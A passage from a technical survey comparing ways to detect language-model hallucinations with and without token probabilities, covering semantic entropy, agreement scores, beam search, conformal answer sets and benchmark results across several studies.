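Agreement scores also need only text, but they compare repeated answers instead of using the model's own rating. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, sometimes answers "KRAS G12C", which is correct, and sometimes "KRAS G12D". The paper uses the term *confabulations* for wrong answers like this, which change from one random sample to the next. These are the errors that agreement scores can find.

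### Collecting the answers

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a temperature and a number of samples.
2. Send the question that many times, in separate requests.
3. Decide which answers mean the same.
4. Compute a score.

The requests have to be independent. If the user asks for ten answers in one message, the model writes each answer with the earlier ones in its context. A fixed seed or a cache that returns stored replies would also make the answers agree, even when independent samples would differ.

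Most studies generate the *main answer*, which the user will see, separately from the samples. Farquhar and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1 for the main answer and 1 for ten samples. At a temperature of 1, the share of samples that give a particular answer estimates the probability the model assigns to it. A lower temperature exaggerates agreement. If "Canberra" has a probability of 0.80, all ten samples give that answer about 11% of the time at a temperature of 1, but about 70% at 0.5.

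The evidence on the best temperature is mixed. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) reported the highest AUROC at a temperature of 0.5, because higher temperatures made the answers more varied but less accurate. The 2024 study found that sampling details made little difference. If the model's temperature is adjustable, a team can start at 1 and try a lower value on its own graded answers.

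Both studies used ten samples, and Kuhn and colleagues report that fewer than 20 are often enough. More samples improve the estimate, but each one adds to the cost.

### Deciding which answers mean the same

For labels, numbers and names, a program can often ignore capitalization and punctuation and compare the text directly. For sentences, it has to compare meanings. Kuhn and colleagues treat two answers as equivalent if each *entails* the other, meaning each must be true when the other is. For example, "The capital of France is Paris" and "France's capital is Paris" entail each other. The program has to include the question in the comparison, because "Paris" alone doesn't state anything that a longer answer could entail.

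A small *natural language inference* (NLI) model can do the comparison. Given two texts, it estimates the probability that the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. When Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 answers by hand, their NLI model was right 92.7% of the time on trivia questions and 95.5% on questions about a passage. Farquhar and colleagues mostly used GPT-3.5 for this step because its judgments agreed well with people's.

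The program can group ten answers without comparing all 45 pairs. It compares each new answer with one member of each existing group, and starts a new group if none matches. If the ten answers end up in groups of 7, 2 and 1, this takes between 11 and 23 comparisons, depending on their order.

Strict grouping can create false disagreement. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 70B answered "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the answers went into separate groups and semantic entropy flagged a correct answer. A team can avoid many such cases by specifying a fixed level of detail in the prompt, for example with "give only the year".

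### Three agreement scores

Suppose the main answer to the question about Australia's capital is "Canberra". Of ten samples, four are "Canberra", three are "The capital is Canberra", two are "Sydney" and one is "Melbourne". These form groups of 7, 2 and 1.

| Score | Definition | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact-match rate | Share of samples with the same text as the main answer | 0.40 |
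| Average non-contradiction | 1 − average probability that a sample and the main answer contradict each other | 0.70 |
| Semantic entropy | −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, where pₖ is the share of samples in group k | 0.80 |

The exact-match rate misses the three samples that give the right city in a full sentence, so it works best for labels and very short answers.

Average non-contradiction uses the NLI model's probabilities without grouping the samples. If the NLI model gives a 2% chance of contradiction to each of the seven samples that name Canberra and 95% to each of the other three, the score is 1 − (7 × 0.02 + 3 × 0.95) / 10 = 0.70. Because the NLI model's estimate can depend on which text comes first, some versions average both orders.

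For semantic entropy, the calculation is:

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

The entropy is in *nats* because the logarithms are natural. It is 0 when ten answers share one meaning and ln 10, or about 2.30, when all ten differ in meaning. High values indicate doubt, as with token entropy.

Semantic entropy doesn't depend on which answer is the main one. If the main answer had been "Melbourne", the entropy would still be 0.80, while the exact-match rate would fall to 0.10. This rarely matters, because main answers generated at a low temperature usually belong to the largest group. When it does matter, a simple alternative is the share of samples in the main answer's group, which here would be 0.70 for "Canberra" and 0.10 for "Melbourne".

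### Semantic entropy with and without token probabilities

The version above only counts answers, but Kuhn and colleagues originally defined semantic entropy with token probabilities. They add up the probabilities of the sampled answers in each group. In their example, a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy of the three texts is 0.94. Merging the first two gives groups of 0.9 and 0.1 and lowers the entropy to 0.33, which better reflects the model's uncertainty about the city.

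Farquhar and colleagues use length-normalized probabilities, which can add up to more than 1, so they divide each group's total by the sum over all groups before computing the entropy. They developed the count-only version, *discrete* semantic entropy, because GPT-4 did not return token probabilities at the time.

With few samples, the two versions can give very different results. Suppose three samples are "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "Sydney", with probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.05. Counting gives groups of 2/3 and 1/3 and an entropy of 0.64. Weighting by probability gives groups of 0.94 and 0.06 and an entropy of 0.22. The probabilities show that "Sydney" was an unlikely draw, which the counts can't show. With more samples, the count-only version approaches the true distribution.

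Farquhar and colleagues tested how dropping the probabilities affects performance. They used six open-weight models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and five sets of questions covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, web searches and simple math. GPT-4 graded the answers, which were about a sentence long. The probability-weighted version had an average AUROC of 0.790. The count-only version performed similarly, although they give no separate average for it in the main text.

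The same test suggests that so little was lost because most of the benefit came from grouping answers by meaning, which requires only text. Ordinary entropy, which uses the same token probabilities without grouping, averaged only 0.691. P(True), which also uses token probabilities, averaged 0.698.

An earlier result from Kuhn and colleagues suggests a larger loss. They compared weighted semantic entropy with a simple count of the groups, using OPT, an older open-weight model with 30 billion parameters.

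| Questions | Average groups, right answers | Average groups, wrong answers | AUROC, number of groups | AUROC, weighted semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 1.89 | 3.89 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| About a passage | 1.27 | 1.77 | 0.66 | 0.77 |

The gaps of 0.04 and 0.11 overstate the value of token probabilities, because counting the groups also ignores their sizes. Groups of 7, 2 and 1 answers get the same score as groups of 4, 3 and 3. Kuhn and colleagues also graded answers by word overlap, which can distort comparisons.

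The 2024 result is encouraging for customers whose provider withholds token probabilities. It shows that someone who already pays for ten samples loses little by not weighting them by probability. However, other scores that use token probabilities may still do better than ten unweighted samples. The result also comes from 2023 models, and semantic entropy collapsed on the much newer GPT-5.4.

### What a small sample misses

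If a model gives its most likely answer a probability of 0.9, the chance that ten independent samples all give that answer is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. In those cases the user sees complete agreement and no sign of another answer.

| Probability of the favourite answer | Unanimous with 5 samples | With 10 samples | With 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 60% | 36% |
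| 0.90 | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 0.80 | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 0.50 | 3% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Ties in agreement scores matter most for accurate models, which give the same answer every time to many questions. Those questions all get the same score, so a reviewer can't tell which to check first. Token probabilities can distinguish an answer with probability 0.99 from one with probability 0.90 using only one reply per question, at least when the answer is a short label or name.

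*Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how agreement between samples can hide an error. A model is asked for the capital of the Australian state of Victoria, which is Melbourne. It gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.90 and "Melbourne" 0.07. All five sampled answers are "Canberra", so the agreement is 5 out of 5. The token probabilities also favour the wrong answer, but they show some doubt and include the right one.

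Small samples also make estimates of semantic entropy too low on average. For two meanings with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the true entropy is 0.33. The count-only estimate averages about 0.27 with ten samples and 0.22 with five, mainly because many sets of samples miss the second meaning.

More samples help only slowly. Su, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *API Is Enough*, calculate how many a user would need to estimate an answer's probability to within a margin ε, with 95% confidence and in the worst case:

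number of samples = (1.96 / 2ε)²

Estimating an answer's probability with a margin of error of 1 percentage point takes 9,604 samples, and a margin of 10 points takes 97. With ten samples, the margin is about 31 points. But finding errors only requires ranking the answers, which tolerates far more noise than estimating each probability.

The ranking is still coarse. Five answers can form only seven patterns of group sizes, from all five in one group to each in its own, so semantic entropy computed from counts alone has seven possible values and many questions tie. Token probabilities would break most of these ties.

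### Graded similarity and unseen answers

Some scores get more information from the same samples by measuring *how far* answers agree. For each pair of answers, an NLI model estimates the probability of entailment in both directions, and the program averages the two. In the BSkyB case, suppose the probability that "1 October 1998" entails "1998" is 0.98, and the reverse is 0.10. The average is 0.54, which indicates partial agreement, while strict grouping would count none. The uncertainty score is one minus the average over all pairs. Wang and Zhang describe several variants, such as kernel language entropy, which also gives half credit when one answer neither entails nor contradicts the other.

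Comparing *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, is quicker but riskier, because two sentences that differ only in a date have very similar embeddings even though at most one can be right.

Another remedy estimates the total probability of meanings that didn't appear in the sampled answers. The standard Good–Turing estimate is the number of meanings that appeared exactly once divided by the number of sampled answers. In the example with groups of 7, 2 and 1, only "Melbourne" appeared once, so the estimate is 1/10.

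A correction known as the Chao–Shen estimator uses this figure to adjust the entropy. It first reduces the groups' shares from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.63, 0.18 and 0.09, leaving 0.10 for unseen meanings. It then divides each group's term in the entropy by the chance that ten samples would include that group at all:

corrected entropy = −Σ qₖ ln qₖ / (1 − (1 − qₖ)¹⁰)

Here qₖ is the reduced share. The result is 1.00 instead of 0.80 because small groups now also account for groups the sample missed.

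Neither remedy helps when all ten answers are identical. Graded similarity then shows full agreement, and the estimated probability of unseen meanings is 0 because no meaning appeared exactly once. The user can only calculate an upper limit on the combined probability of other answers. If that probability were above 26%, ten identical samples would occur less than 5% of the time. With five samples, the limit is 45%.

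### Replacing random samples with likely ones

If the model's token probabilities are available, a user can avoid random sampling. Fadeeva and colleagues use *beam search*, which keeps the most probable partial answers at each step and extends all of them. This produces a list of different answers with their probabilities, whereas random sampling may produce the same answer many times. In their test with Gemma 3 4B on trivia questions, 30% to 50% of random samples repeated an earlier one when answers were two to four tokens long.

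They then measure disagreement with the main answer, weighting each candidate by its probability:

disagreement = Σ wᵢ × (1 − similarity of candidate i to the main answer)

The weight wᵢ is the candidate's probability divided by the total for all candidates. In one illustration, a model is asked who sang "Thriller". Five random samples give "Prince" three times and "Michael Jackson" twice, so agreement with the right answer is 0.40. Beam search finds "Michael Jackson" at 0.39 and "M. Jackson" at 0.19, for a total of 0.58.

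The two approaches make different kinds of error. Random sampling is right on average but varies from run to run, with a typical error of at most 1/(2√M) for M samples. Beam search has no random error, but it ignores every answer outside its list. Its error can't exceed the probability of those omitted answers. Beam search is therefore certain to be more accurate when

probability covered by the list > 1 − 1/(2√M)

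For ten candidates, the threshold is 0.842. Only 22.7% of the trivia questions reached it, but the threshold is based on the worst case, and beam search often does better even on questions that fall below it.

Fadeeva and colleagues compared the two on six sets of questions, with ten candidates each. They used the prediction–rejection ratio, which is 0 when rejecting answers by their scores works no better than chance and 1 when the worst answers are always rejected first.

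| Model | Random samples | Beam search |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.505 | 0.543 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, post-trained | 0.379 | 0.417 |
| Gemma 3 4B, base | 0.630 | 0.650 |
| Gemma 3 4B, post-trained | 0.206 | 0.252 |
| Qwen 3 8B, base | 0.477 | 0.478 |
| Qwen 3 8B, post-trained | 0.327 | 0.355 |

The average gain is about 0.03. Most of the individual gains are close to the margin of error, but all six are positive, and three other scores also improved or stayed level on every model. The advantage was clearest for short answers and disappeared for answers of around seven tokens, where random samples repeat less often.

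By this second measure too, users lose only a modest amount when a provider withholds token probabilities. Most customers of commercial models couldn't use the method anyway, because it needs control over how the model generates text. For a one-token label, the list of top alternatives already gives the same information in a single reply.

### Twenty-four black-box methods compared

A user who can see only a model's text can choose from dozens of agreement scores and combinations. In the broadest recent comparison, published in June 2026, Wang and Zhang tested 24 methods on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5 mini. They used 500 questions from each of four sets. Three sets were open-ended and covered trivia, questions that combine several facts, and conversations about a passage. The fourth was a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.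 For most methods that rely on repeated answers, they sampled five answers at a temperature of 1.

The table shows average AUROC for some of the methods. The open-ended column averages over 12 combinations of model and question set, and the other column averages over the four models.

| Method | Open-ended questions | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| One stated number | 0.722 | 0.758 |
| Stated probabilities for several candidates, one reply | 0.771 | 0.795 |
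| Semantic entropy, count-only | 0.761 | 0.692 |
| Average non-contradiction | 0.783 | not tested |
| Average pairwise entailment | 0.782 | not tested |
| Stated probabilities for several candidates, five replies | 0.825 | 0.844 |
| SteerConf | 0.826 | 0.765 |
| T3 | not applicable | 0.858 |

Semantic entropy, the best-known agreement score, did worse than most of its competitors. Average non-contradiction, the measure behind SelfCheckGPT, and graded entailment each beat it by about 0.02. Asking the model once to divide its confidence among several candidate answers also worked slightly better on open-ended questions. Semantic entropy scored low on TruthfulQA, as expected if models consistently repeat common misconceptions.

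The strongest methods combined agreement with stated confidence. In the simplest, the model states its confidence in each of the five replies. The method then groups the answers by meaning, averages the confidence within each group, and chooses the answer with the highest average. SteerConf instead varies the prompt, from very cautious to very confident. It multiplies the average stated confidence by a measure of how stable that confidence was and by the share of replies that gave the most common answer. If these three values are 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8, the score is 0.58.

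Another combination, DiNCo, averaged 0.817 on open-ended questions. It reduces the stated confidence in an answer when competing answers also receive high confidence. If the stated confidences are 0.85 for Canberra, 0.30 for Sydney and 0.10 for Melbourne, they total 1.25, and the corrected confidence in Canberra is 0.85 / 1.25 = 0.68. The full method also adjusts for overlap between the competing answers. DiNCo then averages the corrected confidence with an agreement score, so an agreement of 0.70 would give a result of 0.69.

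The best method depended on the model. SteerConf ranked answers best for the two Qwen models, and stated probabilities from five replies did best for DeepSeek-V3.2. For GPT-5 mini, the best results came from a similar method in which the model gives two candidate answers whose probabilities need not add up to 1. On the multiple-choice questions, T3 did best. In T3, the model writes an argument for each option before assigning probabilities.

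GPT-5 mini is the most relevant of the four models here because OpenAI doesn't return its token probabilities. On its open-ended answers, semantic entropy averaged only 0.717, while asking the model to state probabilities for several candidate answers averaged 0.817 and took only one reply. Wang and Zhang suggest that GPT-5 mini varies its wording more, which makes equivalent answers harder to recognize.

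Sampling several replies doesn't always improve calibration. GPT-5 mini got about 95% of the conversation questions right, and the confidence it stated in a single reply had an ECE of 0.010. Combining five replies raised the ECE to 0.108, because a few stray samples were enough to make the confidence in correct answers too low.

Small differences in these results may not mean much. With GPT-5 mini, each conversation test contained only about 20 to 35 wrong answers, too few to measure AUROC precisely. The methods that choose their own answer were graded on slightly different answers from the rest. Five samples may also be too few to show agreement scores at their best. In a separate test on Qwen3-4B, their AUROC rose with more samples, while the AUROC of stated confidence fluctuated. The benchmark has no token scores, so it can rank the substitutes but can't show how far they fall short of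 token scores.

### Answer sets with a coverage guarantee

Users can also measure agreement without token probabilities and apply *conformal prediction*, which produces a set of possible answers guaranteed to include the right one with a chosen probability, such as 80%. A set with one answer suggests confidence, but a person should probably check when the set is large.

Su and colleagues adapted the method to models that return only text. A simplified version, based only on how often each answer appears, works like this:

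1. Collect calibration questions with known answers and sample the model several times on each.
2. Score the *right* answer to each question as 1 minus the share of samples that gave it. If no sample gave it, the score is infinite.
3. Sort the scores and find the threshold. With n questions and an allowed error rate α, it is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new question, keep every sampled answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

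With 99 calibration questions and an allowed error rate of 20%, the threshold is the 80th lowest score. If that score is 0.7, the program keeps every answer that makes up at least 30% of the samples. Ten samples split into groups of 7, 2 and 1 give a set with one answer, while groups of 4, 3 and 3 give a set with three.

If the new question comes from the same source as the 99 others, its right answer's score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. The set includes the right answer if that rank is in the first 80, which guarantees an 80% chance of inclusion. This guarantee holds even if frequency is a poor measure of confidence, but a poor measure makes the sets larger. Withholding token probabilities therefore affects only how useful the sets are.

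Frequency alone produces many ties, so Su and colleagues add the entropy of the samples and each answer's similarity to the most common one. In a test on trivia questions with an allowed error rate of 20%, this reduced the average set size from nearly 6.5 answers to 4.27.

They then used Llama 2 13B to compare their method with three conformal methods that use token probabilities. The table shows the average number of answers per set, where smaller is better.

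| Questions | Allowed error rate | Text only | Best with token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 20% | 2.19 | 2.25 |
| Trivia | 30% | 1.08 | 1.21 |
| Web searches | 35% | 5.33 | 4.54 |
| Web searches | 40% | 2.68 | 2.86 |
| Web searches | 50% | 1.06 | 1.27 |

Doing without token probabilities didn't worsen the results in four of these five cases. But Llama 2 is an old model, and Su and colleagues didn't test any closed ones. They also used thousands of labelled questions for calibration, and more to set the weights in the score. The theory holds with far fewer, but the actual coverage then varies more from one calibration set to the next.

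The allowed error rates are high because the right answer is sometimes missing from all the samples. If it is missing for more than about 20% of calibration questions, the threshold for a 20% error rate is infinite, and no set of sampled answers can meet the target. A team that needs 95% coverage therefore needs a model that produces the right answer at least occasionally on about 95% of its questions.

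The guarantee also assumes that calibration questions and new ones are drawn independently from the same source, so the team has to recalibrate when the questions or the model change. Coverage is guaranteed only on average over all questions, so it can be lower for some kinds of question or some set sizes. On the web searches, with a target of 65%, coverage was 61.1% for the worst-covered group of set sizes. A team that automatically accepts every set with one answer should therefore measure the accuracy of those answers separately.

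## Direct comparisons of accuracy with and without token probabilities

On short factual answers, token probabilities identify errors slightly better than ten sampled answers do, and much better than the confidence a small model states. On math and science questions, agreement between samples often works better than token probabilities. Five studies support these findings by computing scores with and without token probabilities for the same model and questions. Most of the models they tested are small or old, and the tests of newer commercial models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, used at most 200 questions per dataset.

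### Short factual answers

Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, tested whether the first token of an answer already carries most of the information that users get from sampling. The model writes one answer, always choosing the most likely token. The program skips spaces, punctuation and openings such as "Answer:", and takes the 100 most likely candidates for the first token of the actual answer. It rescales their probabilities to add up to 1 and computes:

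first-token confidence = 1 − entropy / ln 100

If "Canberra" has a probability of 0.80, "Sydney" 0.15 and "Melbourne" 0.05, the entropy is 0.61 and the confidence is 0.87.

Gabriel and Wang compared this score with two scores computed from text alone. The agreement score was the share of ten sampled answers that had the same meaning as the main answer, and the stated confidence was a number from 0 to 100. They used 1,000 trivia questions and 1,000 questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions that the models mostly got wrong. The table shows AUROC.

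| Questions | Model | First-token confidence | Agreement, ten samples | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.887 | 0.874 | 0.632 |
| PopQA | Mistral 7B | 0.842 | 0.775 | 0.701 |
| PopQA | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.895 | 0.867 | 0.782 |
| Trivia | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.794 | 0.778 | 0.614 |
| Trivia | Mistral 7B | 0.727 | 0.724 | 0.696 |
| Trivia | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.772 | 0.741 | 0.774 |
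| Average | | 0.820 | 0.793 | 0.700 |

The lead over agreement was statistically significant in three of the six cases (Mistral on PopQA and Qwen on both datasets). Gabriel and Wang therefore conclude that using one token matches, rather than beats, using ten samples.

As a rough illustration of these averages, suppose 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong and a team can review only 200. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, the team would find about 108 of the errors with an AUROC of 0.820, about 100 with 0.793, and about 78 with 0.700. It would find about 40 by picking answers at random. In this range, each additional 0.01 of AUROC helps the team find two or three more errors.

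The two better scores also overlap heavily. Their correlation averaged 0.67, and combining them raised AUROC by an average of only 0.021 over first-token confidence alone. The overlap makes sense for short answers, because the samples are drawn from the same distribution that the token probabilities describe directly.

Customers of a commercial API would have to adapt the method, since APIs return at most about 20 candidates per token. The loss is probably small, because the top 20 usually cover nearly all of the probability, but Gabriel and Wang didn't test shorter lists. The prompt also has to make the model begin with the answer, not with words such as "The capital is". Gabriel and Wang drew their samples at a temperature of 0.7, which makes the samples agree more than they would at a temperature of 1 and may have put the agreement score at a disadvantage.

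### An older commercial model

Bouchard and Chauhan found that agreement scores were slightly more accurate than token-probability scores on Gemini 1.0 Pro, an early Google model. They took 1,000 questions from each of six benchmarks and generated a main answer and 15 sampled answers for each question. They computed six agreement scores and two token-probability scores (length-normalized likelihood and minimum token probability).

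They measured F1 with right answers as the positive class. F1 combines the share of accepted answers that were right with the share of right answers that were accepted. Each cell of the table gives the best agreement score first and the better token score second.

| Benchmark | F1 | Accepted answers that were right | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense, multiple choice | 0.81 / 0.80 | 69% / 73% | 97% / 87% |
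| School science, multiple choice | 0.95 / 0.93 | 92% / 94% | 98% / 93% |
| Web searches (NQ-Open) | 0.57 / 0.56 | 51% / 56% | 64% / 56% |
| PopQA | 0.53 / 0.46 | 43% / 48% | 69% / 45% |
| School math (GSM8K) | 0.58 / 0.51 | 64% / 48% | 54% / 55% |
| School math (SVAMP) | 0.89 / 0.86 | 86% / 81% | 91% / 90% |

Agreement had a higher F1 than the token score on all six benchmarks, but the other columns show a clear advantage only on math. On GSM8K, the two scores accepted about the same share of the right answers, but 64% of the answers accepted by agreement were right, against 48% for the token score. On four of the other benchmarks, the token score accepted fewer right answers, but a larger share of the answers it accepted were right. That difference may come from the thresholds used rather than from which score ranks answers better.

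The comparison also favors agreement because it sets the best of six agreement scores against the better of only two other scores. F1 can also be high even for a weak score when most answers are right. Gemini answered about 70% of the SVAMP questions correctly, so accepting every answer would give an F1 of 0.82.

Bouchard and Chauhan also had language models judge each answer as correct, incorrect or uncertain. The best judge had a lower F1 than the better token score on every benchmark. They did not compute token scores for GPT-3.5, the other model they tested, because the version they used did not return token probabilities.

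### Seventeen datasets and three levels of access

The broadest comparison is OpenHalDet, in which Li and colleagues ran every detector on the same answers from four open-weight models. The table shows AUROC averaged over all 17 datasets and over the detectors at each level of access.

| Model | Text only (4 scores) | With token probabilities (5 scores) | With activations (8 scores) |
|---|---|---|---|
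| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.661 | 0.665 | 0.659 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.676 | 0.678 | 0.691 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.606 | 0.646 | 0.650 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.618 | 0.652 | 0.658 |

Token probabilities appear to add almost nothing for the Llama models and 0.03 to 0.04 for the Qwen models. But these figures average several scores, some of them poor, whereas a user would choose one good score. Three of the five scores that use token probabilities also need five samples. One of those three, semantic entropy, averaged only 0.58 to 0.62.

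Semantic entropy may have done poorly partly because Li and colleagues weighted each sample by the probability of its whole text, without correcting for length. A sample with a log-probability of −2 gets 148 times the weight of one with a log-probability of −7. One short sample can therefore get nearly all the weight, which makes the entropy close to 0 even when the samples disagree.

Individual scores make the comparison clearer. The third column below shows the best-performing of the three agreement scores for each model. The last column shows a version of P(True).

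| Model | Stated confidence | Best agreement score, five samples | Perplexity | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.580 | 0.693 | 0.664 | 0.672 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.638 | 0.719 | 0.732 | 0.697 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.595 | 0.625 | 0.648 | 0.718 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.618 | 0.627 | 0.686 | 0.706 |

A token score ranked first for three of the four models. For the two Qwen models, it beat the best agreement score by 0.08 to 0.09.

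The averages hide large differences between tasks. For each task, the next table shows the AUROC of perplexity minus that of the best text-only score, so a positive number means that using token probabilities worked better.

| Task | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering (8 datasets) | 0.000 | +0.023 | +0.041 | +0.028 |
| Tool calls | −0.045 | +0.044 | +0.092 | +0.097 |
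| Summaries | −0.121 | 0.000 | −0.039 | −0.048 |
| Math | −0.100 | −0.026 | −0.070 | −0.048 |
| Science problems | −0.228 | −0.094 | −0.068 | −0.110 |

For every model, perplexity matched or beat the best text-only score on question answering but did worse on math and science. Choosing the best of four text-only scores after seeing the results favors the text-only scores, so perplexity's disadvantage on math and science may be somewhat smaller in practice.

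None of the hundreds of AUROCs that Li and colleagues report is below 0.5, although many are close to it. This suggests that they reversed any score that ranked answers the wrong way round, which would turn an AUROC of 0.45 into 0.55. Reversal helps weak scores most, so it may also narrow the gaps in the benchmark. A user could reverse scores this way only with a set of graded answers.

Scores with similar accuracy took very different amounts of computing time. On Llama 3.2 3B, processing 100 answers took 4.5 seconds for perplexity, 10.9 for stated confidence and about 440 for most methods that needed five samples. On the four datasets in this test, perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.773, while the best text-only score, which compares the wording of the samples, had 0.792. The text-only score therefore needed almost a hundred times the computation to gain about 0.02.

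### When every sample is wrong in the same way

Agreement scores have a blind spot that limits how well they can do. When all samples share one meaning, semantic entropy is at its minimum of 0. A wrong answer can then tie with a right one, but it can never look more doubtful. AUROC counts a tie as half, so if u is the share of wrong answers whose samples all agree:

highest possible AUROC = 1 − u/2

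Pawar and colleagues at the bank BNY measured this share on seven datasets. It ranged from 39% on ambiguous questions, which limits AUROC to 0.805, to 99% on summaries of financial texts, which limits it to 0.505. On the financial summaries, semantic entropy scored between 0.487 and 0.504 for the four models they tested, which is no better than chance.

Their results for GPT-5.4, presumably with reasoning off, are the most recent for a commercial model that returns any token probabilities. Most of the datasets had 154 to 200 questions, but the one on long documents had only 30. The table shows AUROC.

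| Dataset | Semantic entropy | Graded similarity | Token score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law questions | 0.507 | 0.538 | 0.721 |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.623 | 0.629 | 0.630 |
| Questions combining several facts | 0.624 | 0.668 | 0.709 |
| Questions about a passage | 0.481 | 0.549 | 0.745 |
| Questions about long documents | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.685 |
| Amounts on handwritten checks | 0.500 | 0.774 | 0.812 |
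| Summaries of financial texts | 0.492 | 0.750 | 0.560 |

The token score beat semantic entropy on all seven datasets, but it needs the same ten samples (20 for the checks), so it doesn't avoid the computation that sampling requires. The score is normally the sum of the average top-k entropy over all samples and the variance of their average log-probabilities. GPT-5.4 returned only one candidate per token, so its score used only the variance. Ten identical texts should have nearly identical log-probabilities, so this variance probably reflects differences in wording too. A user without token probabilities might recover some of that information by comparing the texts.

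The missing candidates probably lowered accuracy somewhat. When Pawar and colleagues recomputed the score for GPT-4.1 mini on the finance questions, AUROC was 0.621 with one candidate per token, 0.721 with three and 0.735 with five.

Semantic entropy may also have done badly because of how the answers were grouped. Two answers went in the same group if the similarity between their embeddings exceeded a cutoff, which was 0.90 for the financial summaries. Summaries that differ in one name or figure can easily exceed that cutoff, so some of the samples counted as unanimous may have disagreed about the fact that was wrong.

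The graded similarity score, called von Neumann entropy, avoids the cutoff. It puts the similarities between all pairs of samples in a matrix, divides by the number of samples, and computes the entropy of the matrix's eigenvalues, which add up to 1. For two answers with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. If s is 1, the entropy is 0. If s is 0.98, the eigenvalues are 0.99 and 0.01 and the entropy is 0.06, so the score can reflect a small difference that grouping would ignore.

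This could explain why graded similarity did so well on GPT-5.4's financial summaries, but on the same dataset its AUROC was only 0.468 for GPT-4.1 mini, 0.496 for GPT-5.1 and 0.306 for Llama 3.3 70B. The token score was also unstable on this dataset. Its AUROC for GPT-4.1 mini fell from 0.610 to 0.309 when Pawar and colleagues generated the model's answers again. Neither score is safe to use for such summaries without testing it on the team's own data.

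The result on the finance and law questions is more reliable. The token score beat the best text-only score for all four models, by 0.06 to 0.23. For GPT-4.1 mini, the 95% interval was 0.66 to 0.81 for the token score and 0.43 to 0.62 for graded similarity. The answers to these questions are exact dates, names and amounts. For one question, the right answer is December 15, 2022, and the model answered December 15, 2021. Such an error changes few tokens and hardly changes the embedding, but the token probabilities may have shown uncertainty about the year.

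Pawar and colleagues compared 13 methods. Eight used token probabilities, and five of those eight were classifiers trained on graded answers. They did not test stated confidence. On every dataset, the best method's interval overlapped with at least one other method's, so the exact rankings mean little. Still, a method using token probabilities came first in 25 of the 26 combinations of model and dataset that they could score.

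### Combining both signals

A user with token probabilities and several samples can use both. CoCoA, which Vashurin and colleagues proposed in 2025, multiplies the model's uncertainty about the main answer by that answer's average disagreement with the samples:

CoCoA uncertainty = −log P(answer) × average of (1 − similarity to each sample)

Suppose "Canberra" has a log-probability of −0.33. Of ten samples, seven have a similarity of 0.98 to it and three have a similarity of 0.05. The average disagreement is then 0.30, and the CoCoA uncertainty is 0.33 × 0.30 = 0.10. If all ten samples had a similarity of 0.98, the average disagreement would be 0.02 and the uncertainty would be 0.33 × 0.02 = 0.007.

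Unlike semantic entropy, CoCoA can give different scores to two questions whose samples all agree. An answer with a probability of 0.20 has a log-probability of −1.61, so the same agreement would give it a score of 0.032, almost five times as high. But if every sample is identical to the main answer and the similarity is exactly 1, the score is 0 whatever the probability. Like its two components, CoCoA misses a wrong answer that the model gives every time with high probability.

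*Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues, 2025) tested CoCoA with ten samples on Llama 3.2 3B. It used sequence likelihood as the token score and the average similarity between five samples as the agreement score. For most scores, it used about 500 questions per dataset, or 310 for the passage questions.

| Questions | AUROC: stated confidence | AUROC: agreement | AUROC: token score | AUROC: CoCoA | ECE: token score | ECE: CoCoA |
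|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 0.646 | not reported | 0.673 | 0.687 | 0.203 | 0.160 |
| About a passage | 0.573 | 0.758 | 0.836 | 0.844 | 0.122 | 0.062 |
| Trivia | 0.700 | 0.793 | 0.841 | 0.841 | 0.147 | 0.167 |
| School math | 0.548 | not reported | 0.838 | 0.786 | 0.104 | 0.081 |

The extra samples improved the ranking very little. CoCoA's AUROC was at most 0.014 higher than the token score's alone, and on math it was 0.052 lower. CoCoA's expected calibration error (ECE) was lower on three of the four datasets. However, Hobelsberger and colleagues scaled both scores from 0 to 1 using the lowest and nearly the highest uncertainty in each test set, so the calibration results depend on which questions were in the test set.

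The gaps between the token score and the agreement score, 0.078 and 0.048, are also uncertain because the two scores were not calculated on the same set of answers. On trivia, 61% of the answers with a token score were right, compared with 51% of those with an agreement score.

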